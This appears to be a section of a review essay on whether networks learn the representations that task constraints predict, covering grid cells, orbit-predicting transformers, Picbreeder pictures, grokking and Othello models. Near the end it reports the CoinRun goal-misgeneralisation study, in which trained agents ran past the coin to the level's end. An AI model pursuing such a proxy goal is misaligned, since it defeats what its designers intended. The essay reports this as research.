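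Whittington and Dorrell, in their paper on how much neuroscience a neuroscientist needs, say that networks trained on path integration learn the same circuits as flies and mammals. But in their grid-cell review, they conclude that standard trained networks and the brain seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. The claim of shared circuits may hold for the fly, which tracks its heading on a ring much like those Chu and colleagues found. For mammalian grid cells, the review's more cautious conclusion is better supported because it takes into account what happens when the grid cells are missing.

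### What the two sides agree on

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated that networks trained to path-integrate almost never develop lattices unless researchers separately build them in. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), the same group concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

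But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a network can track its position well without lattices, and that lattices depend on the targets. The critics also don't reject constraint explanations in general. In their 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that five constraints together might be enough to produce grid cells: non-negative activity, path integration that works the same way everywhere, a very large number of distinguishable positions, resistance to errors, and an even spread of information across cells. A year later, they trained networks with a similar set of constraints and obtained several modules with aligned lattices. Apart from this work and their own model, Dorrell and Whittington know of no model in which several modules emerge as the best solution.

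The revised claim is that grid cells are the best code for position that is precise, allows path integration and respects the limits of real neurons. It does much better than the original claim on tests that compare constraints and remove them one at a time. It does less well on predictions fixed in advance. Researchers have defined "precise" in several ways, and Dorrell and Whittington take this as a sign that the result is robust. This is reasonable for features that appear under all the definitions. But only the nonlinear definition produces several modules, and Dorrell and Whittington introduced it after seeing that linear ones fail. Because they chose the definition partly for this reason, we can't count the number of modules as evidence for it.

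A published review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* raises a related problem. A model that produces grid cells supports the function we gave it if we already know the biological constraints, and can help us find the constraints if we already know the function. The reviewer notes that critics have accused Sorscher and colleagues, among others, of trying to do both at once. As with the denoiser's weight, one result can't settle both questions. The experiments on mice help because they give us evidence about the function that doesn't come from the models.

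The revised theory also predicts more than the facts it was built to explain. Dorrell and colleagues used it in 2023 to predict that the lattices of successive modules should be rotated by small angles relative to one another. The prediction agreed with existing measurements and, according to the review, with new ones from 2025.

Its predictions for other environments have been less accurate. In three dimensions, theories of this kind almost always predict several modules of regular, densely packed lattices. But when researchers recorded from rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame, the places where each cell fired were scattered irregularly. Gily Ginosar and colleagues found no regular lattice in flying bats either. The result in rats might be explained by their having evolved to move mostly over surfaces, so that their grid cells only need to work in two dimensions, but this wouldn't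 explain the result in bats, which also have to keep track of their height.

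## When do networks not behave as the constraints predict?

When a derivation's prediction fails, as it did for grid cells in flying bats, at least one of its premises about the solutions, the training or the environment must be false. Defenders usually reply that the derivation left out a constraint. Adding that constraint restores the fit, but we learn more if the constraint also predicts a result that nobody used in choosing it.

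### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The sun pulls on each planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Predicting orbits well does not show that a network has learned this law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested whether a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems had learned it. On new systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

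They then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a new task, to output the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and the network's answers for the other points were poor. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the answers of a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

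A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone don't reveal how strong the force is. Vafa and colleagues accounted for this by rescaling the forces in the first test so that the largest on each orbit was 1, and by supplying two true values for each test orbit in the second. Missing information about mass therefore shouldn't explain the failure.

Force might just be an unusually hard quantity to learn, so they also designed a broader test, the *inductive bias probe*. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct output was a different linear function of the planet's state (its relative position, its velocity and the masses). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs on new orbits. Any such function gives nearly the same output for nearly identical states, so copies that rely on the state should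 too. The copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

A model can predict orbits well without computing forces. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues' main simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's method fit the data as well as Newton's.

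In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply by adding three constraints. The first is that nearby positions should start out with similar representations. Vafa and colleagues' network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with random embeddings, so it had to learn which tokens were neighbours. Even after training, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of tokens required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem.

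The second constraint is that the network must resist small errors, which otherwise build up when it uses its own predictions as inputs. Adding noise to the inputs during training made it do so. The network then predicted orbits better than the versions that used tokens, but it still represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

The third constraint is a short memory. Under Newton's law, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict its next one. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where gravity there produces an acceleration of 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), then without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

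Liu and colleagues varied how many positions the network could see and checked how well a linear formula could read each quantity from its activations:

| Quantity | $R^2$ with 2 positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and size of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This reply has support beyond the fit it restores, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions based on the form of Newton's law, and changing the network's memory changed which quantity it represented best. But they had to know the law already, so the method wouldn't have helped them discover an unknown one. Two positions also don't rule out ellipses, because they give a planet's position and velocity, which determine its whole orbit in these simulations.

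The network with the longer memory also made better long-range predictions. Minimising loss on this task therefore favours Kepler's method, and the network forms a Newtonian representation only when its builders restrict it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for forces, but Vafa and colleagues point out that when probes can read several quantities from a network, they can't show which of them the network uses. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the short-memory network to predict forces and see whether it recovers Newton's law.

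### One function, many representations

Networks that compute the same function can represent their inputs differently. Suppose two linear networks each have to copy two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to their output. The first network's middle layer could hold $(a, b)$. The second's could hold $(a+b, b)$, and its next layer could subtract $b$ from the first number. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first network's representations are at right angles, while the second's are 45° apart. Someone who compared the two middle layers might think that only the second network treats these inputs as similar.

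In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe all the best solutions for linear networks with two layers of weights. They prove that the middle layer can take almost any form, and they illustrate this by arranging a network's representations in the shape of an elephant. They also took an ordinary nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits and reshaped its activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

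Penalising squared weights removes most of this freedom. In the copying example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first network and 6 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first. Rotating the first network changes neither this total nor the angles between representations, so the penalty determines how similar the representations are to one another but not what each unit does. Whittington and Dorrell would add further constraints to determine each unit's role. Requiring activity to be non-negative removes the freedom to rotate, and penalising long connections makes units with similar roles tend to lie close together.

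Braun and colleagues worked out what a network gains from the restricted solutions, which gives a reason to add these costs beyond restoring the fit to representations we already observe. Small random errors in the weights do about 1.5 times as much damage to the second copying network as to the first, while random errors in the inputs harm both equally. They prove that, in general, networks that best resist errors in their weights must have representations whose similarities depend only on the training data. Neither resisting errors in the inputs nor performing well on new data requires this.

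The prediction held in tests on nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Adding useless units, duplicating units or rescaling weights in ways that left the outputs unchanged made the networks deteriorate faster when their weights became noisy. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes, because the errors partly averaged out.

The theory also offers a way to tell two constraints apart when the inputs are correlated. A penalty on weights produces similarities that depend on both the inputs and the desired outputs, while resistance to errors in the weights produces similarities that follow the desired outputs. Researchers can measure which pattern a network has without knowing its history.

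Whether a given network or brain is subject to either constraint is a separate question. Braun and colleagues say we can't assume, without a specific justification, that systems with the same function have similar representations. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their broader claim, that a few biological constraints determine the brain's algorithms, is far from established. They consider vision especially difficult because researchers often don't know the task, let alone the algorithm.

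### A symmetric picture from a disordered network

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a case where a regularity in the data was missing inside the network. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. One line of breeding produced a nearly symmetric skull.

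Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same design but random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical. In the bred network, symmetric patterns appeared in the early layers, and some individual weights each controlled a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opened. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture. They call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network draws the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

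Someone deriving the network from its data would probably have predicted symmetric units. But training included every pixel, so the network never had to use one side of the skull to predict the other, and a patchwork without symmetric units could reach the same low loss.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar defects. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. They accept that such mistakes can disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder may remain. The skull is a toy example that shows this is possible, but not how common the problem is.

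A defender could reply that the missing constraint is adaptability. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures with interesting variants, so a network survived only if small changes to it produced good pictures. Ordinary training has no such requirement. This explains the difference after the fact, but Lehman and Stanley (2026) used the same idea to make a new prediction in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. If a network represents each regularity once, further training on some of its inputs should do less damage to its outputs for the rest.

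For example, two networks could compute the absolute value of $x$ in different ways. The first finds the size of $x$ and multiplies it by a single weight of 1. The second also multiplies $x$ by 1, but adds $-2x$ when $x$ is negative. Suppose we train both on positive numbers only, until the slope is 1.2. If the first network's weight rises to 1.2, its output for −1 also becomes 1.2, so the function stays symmetric. In the second network, the weight on $x$ rises to 1.2, and the output for −1 becomes −1.2 + 2 = 0.8.

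Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back, using only some of the inputs, and then measured the error on the rest. They compared trained networks with hand-built ones on the absolute value function and with bred ones on pictures. In both cases, the networks with unified representations forgot substantially less.

The prediction applies only to changes that suit the network's existing representation, and even a suitable change can break the symmetry if it is too large. If researchers decided which changes were suitable after seeing what the network forgot, no result could count against the prediction. Lehman and Stanley avoid this by varying suitability in the experiment. They also co-wrote the paper on the skull, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

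### Simple features are represented more strongly

A network's activity can mislead people who study it, even when the network represents everything its task requires. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. A weighted sum of the input's features was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one required a complicated combination of them. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for new inputs. In its last layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%.

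The task required both answers equally, so its requirements can't explain this difference. The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both questions closely resembled one trained only on the easy question. In another experiment, networks trained on the same hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions.

A network that predicts the brain's activity well may not share the brain's task, because the match may come mainly from simple features that many tasks require. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might explain why very different networks match brain activity about equally well.

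One cause of the imbalance is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first get a larger share of the activity. Another is that a network can often represent a complicated feature in several ways. For example, to detect when exactly one of two switches is on, it could add the outputs of a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second", or it could subtract the output of a unit for "both" from that of a unit for "at least one".

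| Switches | Only the first, only the second | At least one, both |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Off, on | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| On, off | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| On, on | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first pair of units takes the same values when both switches are off as when both are on. When only one switch is on, the second pair takes the same values whichever one it is. So no formula can convert either representation into the other, even though the two methods always give the same answer.

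A defender of the constraint-based explanation can add the order of learning to it, which yields new predictions. Training on the hard question first should reduce the imbalance, and making a feature more common, which leads the network to learn it sooner, should strengthen its representation. Researchers observed both effects. The imbalance generally persisted when they penalised large weights, so adding a weight penalty to the argument is not enough. The explanation has to include the course of training, which the general argument leaves out because it assumes only that training ends near the lowest loss.

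### Unfinished training and unfamiliar environments

Training lowers the loss on the examples a network has seen, but the general argument is about the expected loss over all examples. In grokking, these two losses differ for a long time. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a penalty on large weights. It solved at least 99% of the training problems within 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on new ones. Between those two points, the regular patterns that a derivation would predict were still faint.

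Sheppard and colleagues added a constraint that favours regular patterns. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and trained the first network both to divide and to be easy to compress. In the best version they tried, the first network typically needed about one-twelfth as many steps to solve new problems. The idea came from the orderly structure inside Picbreeder's networks, so its success on arithmetic is a new result rather than the product of adding a constraint to make the explanation fit. But they imposed this constraint themselves, so it doesn't explain why networks without it eventually learn to divide. The step count also leaves out the work of training the second network.

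Even a network with the lowest possible expected loss can fail when its environment changes. Lehman and Stanley point out that the absolute value function is identical to a triangle wave between −1 and 1. At $x = 1.5$, the absolute value is 1.5, but a triangle wave that repeats every 2 units gives 0.5. Training data from −1 to 1 can't determine which answer a network should give at 1.5.

The same ambiguity can affect an agent's goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, collecting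 the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so nobody could have derived the agents' goal from the reward and the training levels alone.

To explain the agents' behavior by a preference for simple goals, we would need to know before training that reaching the end of the level is simpler than collecting the coin. Otherwise, we are only fitting the explanation to the result. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to collect it. This confirms that the original levels were compatible with either goal, but it doesn't explain why the agents settled on the end of the level.

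In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with knowledge instead of goals. They trained networks to predict moves in Othello, and the predicted moves were nearly always legal. They then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer without the initial Othello training.

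Vafa and colleagues suggested that the networks group together positions that allow the same legal moves, because training rewarded them only for predicting the next move. This explanation relies only on the existing loss, and it predicts that networks should confuse two different positions more often if the same moves are legal in both. All five types of network did so, both in Othello and in a simpler game of moving along a line.

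The networks had still learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer pretrained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The earlier experiment, in which researchers altered a network's internal representation of the board, showed that such a network can use this representation to choose its moves. A network may therefore rely on a representation for the task it was trained on, as a derivation predicts, but not when it learns something new from a few examples.
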